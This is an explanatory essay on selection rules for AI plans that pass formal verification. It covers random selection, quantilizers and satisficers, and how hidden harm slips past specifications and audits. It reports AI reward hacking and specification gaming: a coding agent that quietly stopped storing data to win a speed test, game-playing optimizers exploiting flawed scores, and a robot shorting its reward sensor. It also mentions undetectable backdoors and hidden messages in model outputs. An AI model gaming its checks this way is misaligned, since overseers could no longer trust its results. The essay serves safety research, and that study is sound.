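# Random, quantile and good-enough selection among options proved safe

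## Provably safe options and the reason not to pick the best one

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a written set of rules. Engineers have long used it on software and chips, and more recently a group of AI researchers has proposed using it on the plans of AI systems. A plan for running a power grid, for example, would take effect only after a program had proved that it keeps every power line below its limit. Many plans may pass such a check, and someone then has to choose one. Picking the plan with the best score for cost or speed is riskier than it looks, because a plan can obey every written rule and still do damage that no rule forbids, and a hard search for high scores tends to find such plans. Several selection rules are meant to limit this danger by making the search less intense.

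### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the design its name and its three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description, in the model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks the system, or a single output, against the specification and issues a proof certificate that other people can audit. Each output has to pass the verifier before it can affect the world.

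The design does not require anyone to understand or trust the AI system that produced the output, only to trust the proof checker. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, which a black-box system can do, but checking one is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

The paper's scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that the probability is zero as a special case. The scale for specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Nobody has a level 7 specification. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are level 3, and most of what follows concerns the gap between levels 3 and 7.

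### What the proof covers

A certificate shows that a plan satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verified safe set consists of the plans that have such a certificate. These plans are "safe" only in that sense, and they can still cause harm if the model contains an error or the specification has a gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee a proof gives. Suppose the specification concerns the next *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then a plan with a valid proof should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%, well below what the word "proof" suggests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach on the grounds that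 a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a sound proof about overheating. The paper also proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when the two diverge.

Gaps in the specification are harder to catch, because the data may look normal. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires only that the number be at the position returned. Given the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, a program that returns the position of the last 20 satisfies this specification, so a verifier would certify it even though it does the wrong thing. In the same study, language models wrote specifications for 581 programming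 contest problems. The best model got 77.8% of them right, and the other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. The models often failed on problems for which they could already write correct code. Contest problems are stated precisely, unlike a requirement such as "Do not harm anyone", and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is a vague notion with disputed borderline cases.

Hidden harm, then, is harm that a plan would cause although it passes verification, because the specification or the world model leaves it out.

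### How far verification has come

Software verification advanced very fast in 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents proved the main security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its reference implementation. Those proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics that people have to trust.

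That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, and the proof does not catch an omission in the trusted lines. Ammann observes more generally in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on verification, that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme. The programme's original plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), included training AI systems to produce verifiable controllers. ARIA dropped that part in late 2025 because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to gain the necessary skills by themselves, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The money went into verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application.

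Verification is much further behind for plans carried out in the world. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on agents built from language models and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a whole task. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept their meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of most such figures as very low, and models have improved since, so the exact percentages matter less than the source of the difficulty, which is again the specification. A large set of verified plans is therefore realistic for software but still mostly hypothetical for hospitals or supply chains.

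### From proposal to action

With a working verifier, a decision goes through five steps. A generator, usually an AI system, proposes candidate plans. The verifier discards any plan it cannot prove safe. A scoring function then measures how well each remaining plan does its job, for instance by the money or hours it saves. A selection rule chooses one plan using the scores, chance, or both. Finally, the system acts on that plan, preferably with a monitor running and a cautious backup policy ready. If the selection rule uses chance, its random values need a trustworthy source. Dalrymple's ARIA plan already mentions checking certain randomised certificates against a random beacon, a public service that publishes random values at set times.

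A set of round numbers makes the effect of each step visible. Take 10,000 equally likely plans, of which 100 are harmful. The verifier accepts 5,000 of them. It catches 95 of the harmful plans, but the other five do their damage in a way the specification leaves out, and they pass. Before verification a plan drawn at random was harmful with probability 1%. Among the accepted plans the rate is 5 in 5,000, or 0.1%. (The verifier also threw out 4,905 harmless plans. That is the usual price of a conservative specification, and it costs performance, not safety.)

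Verification has made the pool ten times safer, but whether it has made the decision ten times safer depends on the selection rule. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, so if one of the five harmful plans ranks first, the maximizer is certain to pick it, even though the other 4,995 plans are harmless.

### Why the top score is suspect

Precautions usually lower a plan's score because they take time or resources, so a plan that skips a precaution nobody thought to require tends to score higher. A harmful plan is therefore likely to come first more often than the one time in a thousand expected if scores were unrelated to hidden harm. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly giving up on storing the data. The database passed every test. A proof would also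 have missed the problem if its specification had not required storage.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure such as a test score or a citation count may track what people care about quite closely in ordinary cases. But selecting hard for the measure favors extreme values, and much of what makes those values extreme may be error in the measure.

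El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model this mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to *G* among the top fraction α of options ranked by *M*. This depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If ξ follows a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the top options, but extremely slowly. If large discrepancies are more common than that, and in particular more common than large values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and further selection does harm. For the bad cases they suggest a rough lower limit on the fraction selected, √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all the options. A correlation of 0.9 then permits selecting only the top 48%, and 0.99 the top 14%. Taking the single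 best of 5,000 plans means selecting the top 0.02%, which by the same formula requires a correlation of about 0.99999998, far higher than any real score achieves.

These limits assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That assumption fails when harm is hidden, because the omission that causes the harm also raises the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a worst case of this kind, in which the discrepancy is most extreme where the goal is worst. The expected value of the goal then falls without bound as selection gets stronger.

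This kind of dependence does harm even when scores follow a bell curve, as the 5,000 plans show. Suppose the scores of the 4,995 harmless plans follow a bell curve, and the scores of the five harmful ones follow the same curve shifted upwards because their omission saves effort. With no shift, the top plan is harmful 0.1% of the time. A shift of one standard deviation raises the chance to about 2.5%, two standard deviations to nearly a quarter, and three to about three quarters. In every case, harmful plans make up only 0.1% of the verified safe set.

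Trials may not reveal the problem, because they often use less optimization than the final system does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. A score that works well under a weak search may therefore fail under a strong one.

### Relieving the pressure

Dalrymple and colleagues saw part of this. They exclude from safety specifications any evaluation of the world that has no upper bound, and explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a system required to keep a temperature below 50 degrees gains nothing by lowering it further once it has met that requirement, but a system told to make the temperature as low as possible would keep trying to lower it.

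The footnote concerns the specification, but the plans are scored after they are verified. If the designers rank the verified plans by profit, the pressure they kept out of the specification returns at the selection step. They could avoid this by making the task pass-or-fail too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests something close to this, with problems in which a system must reach a target state while avoiding forbidden ones. But people who pay for a better power grid generally want the better plan, not just an adequate one, and ARIA's original programme aimed to outperform existing operations. Some ranking is hard to avoid in practice, so designers have to decide how much weight to give it.

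*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the intuition for applying less optimization pressure, which is that finding a way to game the objective takes more pressure than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. Four rules are based on this intuition.

- **Random selection** draws one plan by chance from the verified safe set and ignores the scores.
- **A quantilizer** draws at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution (the probability distribution over plans from which a rule draws, written γ), ranked by score, and in return for the lost performance it offers a proved limit on expected harm.
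- **Best-of-*n*** draws *n* plans from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score.
- **A satisficer** accepts a plan whose score reaches a set threshold, without looking for the best.

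## Drawing at random from the verified set and the risk that remains

Random selection is the easiest of the four rules to analyze, because the scores play no part in it. The system draws plans one at a time from the base distribution γ until the verifier finds a proof that one is safe, then acts on that plan. This procedure, called rejection sampling, does not need a list of the verified safe set. For now, γ gives each of the 10,000 plans in the earlier example the same chance. A later section discusses how to choose γ.

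### How passing changes the risk

Each round draws a plan from the same distribution γ, regardless of earlier rejections. The first plan to pass therefore follows γ with the plans that fail verification removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The scaling factor is 1/P(pass), where P(pass) is the probability that a plan drawn from γ passes. This is the amplification factor of random selection, and no plan becomes more than this many times as likely as it was under γ.

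The risk that remains is a conditional probability:

P(harm given pass) = P(harm and pass) / P(pass)

The numerator is the probability of drawing a plan with hidden harm. It cannot be larger than P(harm), the base rate of harm under γ, so

P(harm given pass) ≤ P(harm) / P(pass)

This upper limit holds even if the verifier catches no harmful plans, so we can use it without judging how good the specification is. In the example, where half of all plans pass, the limit is 2%. The actual rate is 0.1%, because only five harmful plans pass.

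If the designers tighten the specification until only 100 plans pass, including the same five harmful ones, the rate of harmful plans rises to 5%, five times the rate before verification. It rises because the 4,900 additional plans that the stricter verifier rejects are all harmless. The limit, 1% divided by 0.01, is now 100% and rules nothing out.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the general condition in terms of odds. Passing a verifier multiplies the odds that a plan is good by the share of good plans that pass, divided by the share of bad plans that pass. The lenient verifier accepts about 50% of the harmless plans and 5% of the harmful ones, so it improves the odds about tenfold, from 99:1 to 999:1. The strict one accepts about 1% of the harmless plans and 5% of the harmful ones, so it lowers the odds from 99:1 to 19:1. Aksu also shows that when several verifiers are used, each multiplies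 the odds in turn, provided their errors are independent. A second proof checker that works from the same specification does not meet that condition, because it would accept the same five harmful plans.

Tightening a specification normally removes some harmful plans too, so the example is worse than the typical case. Such a case is most likely when the specification is so strict that few honest plans can meet it, but a plan that exploits a gap still can.

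In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications, programs and proofs, then ran the verified programs on hidden tests. On a set of short programming tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts passed the verifier, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed the tests. On a set of contest problems, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts passed, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. As a share of all attempts, programs that passed the verifier but failed the tests were rarer on the contest problems (3.3% against 6.0%). But a much smaller share of attempts passed the verifier there, and dividing by that smaller pass rate reverses the order. The two sets differ in other ways, and a failed test can come from a fault in the translation or the test itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pass rate.

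Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, using an automatic checker much weaker than a proof. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted one, and human experts then reviewed accepted solutions. Of these, 28% were wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. A long run of rejections suggests that correct answers to the problem are rare, which makes wrong answers a larger share of those that pass.

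### The price of rejection

On average it takes 1/P(pass) draws to find a plan that passes, which is two with the lenient verifier and 100 with the strict one. This is also the amplification factor, so the number of rejections can serve as a warning that needs no extra measurement. A system that usually goes through 100 plans for each one it accepts may have raised the risk of harm as much as a hundredfold.

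Proof attempts are now cheap enough to make this kind of sampling practical when the pass rate is not too low. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had AI agents prove all 1,325 theorems about a benchmark's 1,007 programs, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof. At that price, an accepted plan would cost about $120 if one in a hundred plans passed, and over a million dollars if one in a million did. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the programs in the study were all correct. An agent searching for a proof that does not exist can use up its whole time allowance, which was three hours per theorem in the study.

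When verified plans are very rare, the designers can set a maximum number of draws, T, after which the system stops and does nothing. It then finds a verified plan with probability 1 − (1 − P(pass))ᵀ. The probability that a run ends with a harmful plan is at most T × P(harm and pass), since each draw adds at most P(harm and pass). The cap therefore limits the amplification per run to a factor of T, however rare verified plans are. With the strict verifier and T = 10, a run finds a plan about 9.6% of the time and ends in harm about 0.48% of the time, less than half the original 1%. But any plan it finds still has a 5% chance of being harmful. The cap protects people by making the system do nothing in about nine runs out of ten, so restarting it after each failure removes that protection.

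A solver that searches directly for verified plans would avoid the waste, but its output might not follow γ, so the limit above would no longer apply. The section on who supplies the candidate plans covers this problem.

### How often and how bad

So far, each plan has counted as either harmful or harmless, but harms differ enormously in size. Suppose that four of the five harmful plans would each cause $1 million of damage and the fifth would cause $10 billion. A random draw from the 5,000 verified plans then has an expected loss of about $2 million, of which the four smaller harms contribute $800. If a better specification ruled out those four, the rate of harm would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%, but the expected loss would hardly change.

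The conditioning formula works for losses too. If a plan's loss L is never negative, the expected loss given a pass is at most E[L] / P(pass). This bound is a better guide than the harm rate when severities vary, but it requires estimating E[L] under γ, which may depend almost entirely on one plan that nobody has drawn.

### What a clean audit shows

The hidden-harm rate is unknown in practice, but people can estimate it by sampling. They draw plans from γ, run them through the verifier, and examine those that pass for harm of any kind, for instance in a detailed simulation or a small trial. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding no harm in n accepted plans would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so if they find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about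 3,000 accepted plans with no harm found.

Physicians have long used this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, adds that the trials must be independent, the acceptance rule must stay fixed, and the result applies only to the generator configuration that produced the sample. The count must start again if the generator is updated or the specification is revised.

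An audit of this kind would quickly show that the strict verifier accepts harmful plans. At a harm rate of 5%, a sample of 60 accepted plans has about a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful plan, although collecting the sample would take some 6,000 draws. The lenient verifier's 0.1% rate is much harder to detect, since an audit of 300 plans would find no harmful ones about three times out of four. The $10 billion plan has a one in 5,000 chance of being picked on each draw, and even an audit of 3,000 plans would miss it more often than not.

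Clean samples provide very little evidence about rarer harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. When the higher rate is one in a thousand, 520 clean trials lower its odds by only 23%. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

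More sophisticated sampling can estimate the rates of rarer harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe version of a language model, sampling from it, and reweighting the results to match the original model. This method can estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where plain sampling would usually find nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce bad behavior, and their forecasts held up across as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Both methods still need a person or a system that recognizes the harm when it appears in a sample.

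### Filters calibrated on data

Recent statistical work gives guarantees for filters that don't prove an output correct, such as a cut-off on a model's own confidence score. The aim is to keep the error rate among accepted outputs at or below a chosen level α. *LEC* (2025) multiplies the requirement P(error | pass) ≤ α by P(pass), which gives P(error and pass) − α × P(pass) ≤ 0. This form is easier to check on a finite sample, because each accepted error counts 1 − α, each accepted correct output counts −α, and each rejected output counts zero.

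The guarantee can break when designers pick the cut-off on the same data they use to check it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact counterexample and proposes a correction. A designer who keeps adjusting a specification until an audit comes back clean makes the same mistake. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines whether the available data can support any certificate. By the rule of three, 500 accepted examples are too few to certify a filter to a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, even if all 500 are clean.

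Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the amplification directly. They start from a safe base policy, meaning a way of choosing actions whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and a second policy optimized for performance. The combined policy follows the optimized one, except that it caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe one, and then rescales. Records from the safe policy, reweighted to match the combined policy, determine how large β can be. The resulting expected loss is at most

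α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would move if one record changed. In a test on designing artificial sequences modeled on biological molecules, the uncontrolled policy soon produced unusable sequences more than 80% of the time, while the controlled one stayed near the level its users chose.

The guarantee holds on average over situations, so it gives less assurance about any single decision. It also requires much more data when the worst case is very bad. The calibration adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss, B, and if all n real records are clean and have equal weight, the requirement is B/(n + 1) ≤ α. A worst case a thousand times as bad therefore requires about a thousand times as much clean data. The calibration cannot be applied to a catastrophe with no natural upper limit on the damage, because there is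 no finite B.

### Harm that auditors do not recognize

All these estimates count only the harm somebody notices. If auditors recognize a fraction d of the harmful plans they examine, then n clean audits support an upper limit of about 3/(d × n) on the true rate. If d is one tenth, 3,000 clean audits support a limit of 1%, instead of 0.1% with perfect detection. If d is zero, they support no limit. Nobody knows d, and it is probably lowest for hidden harm. If the auditors think like the people who wrote the specification, they will mostly know to look for harms it already covers.

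Rao and colleagues' study suggests how low d can be. Two language models judged solutions from the same groups as the human experts, but flagged only a quarter to a half as many as wrong. An independent test can do better. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes AI agents that wrote security software with 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations. In one component, an agent had swapped two fields in the recipe for the session keys. All the proofs passed, and the opening exchange between the two computers appeared to work. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a separate implementation of the same standard. Most plans for a hospital or a power grid have no separate implementation to compare them with.

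*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that some harms, such as secret messages in images and planted weaknesses in code, can be provably undetectable from the output alone. It proposes filtering outputs by agreement between several models. The sampler picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all k models assign to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k. An output to which only one model assigns a high probability will therefore rarely be accepted. After R rejections the sampler abstains.

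Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where R is the cap on draws and sets the amplification, as T does above. If the safest three of five models would each plant a backdoor once in a million outputs, then R = 100 keeps the probability to at most one in 10,000. The result holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define or detect the harm. It does require that s of the models are safe and that they often assign high probability to the same outputs. Language models may overlap very little, in which case the sampler mostly abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) identifies this as the method's main practical weakness and proposes a variant that adjusts to failed rounds.

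## Drawing from the top fraction: quantilizers

The expected quality of a plan drawn at random from the 5,000 verified ones is only average, which would rarely justify building a verifier and a scoring function. A quantilizer uses the scores but limits how much they can raise any one plan's chance of being chosen. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

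### The definition, including ties

The fraction *q* can be any number greater than 0 and at most 1. At *q* = 1, a quantilizer selects at random from the base distribution γ. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to plans that γ can produce.

The cut-off needs some care, because several plans may tie there. Let M be the lowest score for which the plans scoring above M have a total base probability of at most *q*. Call that total A, and let T be the total base probability of the plans that score exactly M. A *q*-quantilizer then picks plan *a* with probability

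- γ(a) / q, if the plan scores above M
- (γ(a) / T) × (1 − A/q), if it scores exactly M
- 0, if it scores below M

The formula for ties splits the leftover probability among the tied plans in proportion to their base probability, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Other versions order tied plans arbitrarily, and the guarantees below hold for those too.

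Suppose four plans have base probabilities of 5%, 10%, 30% and 55%, and scores of 10, 8, 8 and 5. With *q* = 0.2, the cut-off M is 8, since 5% of the base probability lies above that score and 45% lies at or above it. The top plan gets 5% / 0.2 = 25%. The two plans that score 8 share the remaining 75% in proportion to their base probabilities, so they get 18.75% and 56.25%, and the last plan gets nothing.

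### The limit on amplification and on cost

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Plans scoring above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, and those below it get probability zero. For a tied plan, the formula rearranges to (γ(a)/q) × (q − A)/T. Since M is the lowest score that qualifies, the plans scoring M or more have a total base probability of at least *q*, so A + T ≥ q. Therefore (q − A)/T is at most 1, and the tied plan's probability is at most γ(a)/q.

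A limit on expected cost follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative, so nobody has to write it down or know which plans carry it. If c is 1 for harmful plans and 0 for all others, the result limits the probability of harm. If c is a loss in dollars, it limits the expected loss. In the earlier example with one $10 billion disaster among the 5,000 plans, a random draw had an expected loss of about $2 million, so a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected loss of at most about $20 million.

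The quantilizer's factor multiplies the one from verification. If γ is the distribution before verification, and a fraction P(pass) of it passes, the two steps together can make a plan up to 1/(P(pass) × *q*) times as likely as it was under γ. With *q* = 0.1, that is 20 times for the lenient verifier, which passes half of all plans, and 1,000 times for the strict one, which passes one in a hundred.

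### The 5,000 verified plans

In the worst case, the five harmful plans in the running example have the five highest scores. A 0.1-quantilizer then draws from 500 plans that include all five, so the probability of harm is 1%. At *q* = 0.01 it draws from 50 plans, and the probability is 10%. At *q* = 0.001 it draws from only the five harmful plans, so harm is certain.

The worst case may not occur, so the table also shows the three milder cases used earlier, in which the harmful plans' scores are shifted up by one, two or three standard deviations.

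| Rule | Plans it draws from | Worst case | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 500 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 50 | 10% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | 5 | 100% | 1.8% | 13% | 40% |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 2.5% | nearly 25% | about 75% |

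When the omission raises the score a lot, the 0.1-quantilizer almost reaches its limit, so the limit is not overly pessimistic in the cases that matter most. Quantilizing is safer than choosing the top-scoring plan, but the plan it selects scores lower. That plan averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean at *q* = 0.1 and 2.67 at *q* = 0.01, while the best of 5,000 plans typically scores about 3.7.

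### What Taylor's optimality theorem assumes

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a higher expected score under the same limit on cost. The limit is that for every possible non-negative cost, the rule's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost. One such cost is 1 for a single plan *a* and 0 for all the others, so the limit caps the probability of *a* at γ(a)/q, and likewise for every other plan. To get the highest expected score under these caps, a designer gives the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which produces a *q*-quantilizer.

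Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the theorem in terms of guaranteed performance. True performance is the score minus a hidden cost, and we know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under γ. Any selection rule raises some plan's probability the most, say by a factor of 1/q. If all the hidden cost is on that plan, the rule's expected hidden cost can reach k/q. A *q*-quantilizer has the same worst case and an expected score at least as high.

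A rule that can choose a plan with zero probability under γ has no guarantee, because a limit on the average cost under γ does not limit that plan's cost. Many machine-learning methods combine imitation and optimization by adding the two objectives and taking the single best action. When actions vary continuously, as the settings of a motor do, each exact action has a base probability of zero, and Carey points out that these methods can then suffer unlimited hidden losses.

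The theorem assumes that the hidden effect is never a benefit, that its average under γ is known to be small, and that nobody knows anything else about where the harm is. But people often know that harm is more likely near the top. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* therefore suggested drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Another reader doubted that this would help much, since bad plans probably exist in that range too.

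The doubter is right about the worst case. The band also contains 10% of the plans, so the cap is still 10, and the average score falls from about 1.75 standard deviations to 1.3. But if the harmful plans score three standard deviations higher, drawing from the band reduces the harm rate from 1.0% to about 0.06%. If they score only one standard deviation higher, the rate falls from about 0.4% to 0.2%. A designer with good reason to believe that hidden harm raises scores can therefore do better than a quantilizer, but if that belief is wrong, the designer gets a lower average score for no benefit.

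### Choosing *q*

A quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden damage. Lowering *q* raises both terms, so the guarantee is usually highest at an intermediate value. Suppose each of the five harmful plans does damage equal to ten standard deviations of score, so that k is 0.1% × 10 = 0.01. If scores follow a bell curve, the guarantee is −0.01 at *q* = 1, rises to about 1.65 at *q* = 0.1, peaks at about 1.94 near *q* = 0.026, then falls to 1.67 at *q* = 0.01 and −6.6 at *q* = 0.001.

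Someone who looks only at the scores would not notice the fall, because the average score keeps rising, from 2.3 at the best *q* to 3.4 at *q* = 0.001. *Embedded Agency* objects to quantilizers because performance seems to improve as the designers lower *q*, until a failure that may be sudden. To find the right *q*, they need k, the average hidden cost under γ, and the audits described earlier can only give an upper limit on the part of that cost that auditors recognize.

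No setting helps if every high-scoring plan is harmful. If the only way to reach a good score on a task is to exploit an omission, the top 10% contains only such exploits, and the cap holds only because γ rarely produced good scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that reducing optimization pressure does not repair an unreliable score.

### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

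So far the hidden part of performance could only lower it, but Carey also let it raise performance. In this version, true performance is the score U plus a hidden reward I, whose average under the base distribution is at least −k. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, so the assumption is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will mostly do it properly when demonstrating. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how high or low the hidden reward can be.

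If it has an upper limit c but no lower limit, quantilizing has the best guarantee. (Depending on the scores and on k, the best *q* may turn out to be 1, which is plain imitation.) The guaranteed performance is

E_Q[U] − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) × c

The formula comes from applying the cost limit to c − I, which is never negative. With c = 0 it reduces to the earlier one. A positive c makes the limit much weaker: for *q* = 0.1 and k = 0.01, hidden effects can cost at most 0.1 if c is 0, but up to 9.1 if c is 1. The demonstrations may contain rare harms that frequent hidden benefits offset on average, and a quantilizer might reproduce the harms without the benefits. MIRI's summary lists as a known weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

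If the hidden reward has a lower limit −c but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either optimizing or imitating. Optimizing guarantees at least the maximum score minus c, and imitating guarantees at least the average score minus k. A quantilizer with *q* below 1 never picks the plans under its cut-off. Those plans could have enormous hidden benefits, which would keep the average hidden reward under γ at or above −k even if every plan above the cut-off lost c. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore only its own average score minus c, which is no better than the optimizer's and usually worse.

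If the hidden reward is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy picks some plan more often than the demonstrators do and some other plan less often. The first plan could carry a huge harm and the second a huge benefit, in proportions that cancel under γ, so the strategy's expected loss has no limit.

For verified plans, the case with an upper limit is most natural when the score already counts nearly everything good about a plan, so surprises are mostly bad. A cost-cutting schedule for a power grid probably fits this case. A plan for medical research might not, because much of its value could come from discoveries that the score doesn't count.

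### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three video-game-like tasks, giving the learner a flawed score in each and keeping the true one for evaluation. The base distribution was recorded human play. Each quantilizer used a neural network trained to copy the players' actions in the top fraction *q* of recordings, ranked by the flawed score. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained to copy all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner, which learned by trial and error to maximize the flawed score.

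In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley as fast as possible. The flawed score rewarded being far to the right at each step, and the optimizer learned to stay on the right-hand hill without going on to the finish. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. Its flawed score was the average forward lean, and the optimizer leaned over and fell. In Video Pinball, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and collected points, and the true score subtracted a penalty for this trick. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. (The two sources that Carey names for the Hopper recordings add up to 3,735.)

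With five runs per method, the quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizer in all three tasks. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation, which copies everyone, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey's text gives the range of *q* as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the one clear improvement over imitation used a value outside the stated range.

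The quantilizer did best in Hopper, although in theory it has a guarantee only in Video Pinball. That is the only task in which the hidden reward has an upper limit, since the trick can only lose points. One likely reason for the Hopper result is that human players who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean also selected better players. Sample size may matter as well. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. Carey adds that the guarantees apply to the exact quantilizer, and a trained network only approximates it.

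The results are decent evidence that mild selection avoids the worst failures of optimizing a bad score, but weak evidence that it is better than imitation, which also avoided those failures.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a reward that may be wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best agent with full knowledge would. Without any assumptions about the errors, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, because for all the robot knows, the shower might be the one place where the reading is correct.

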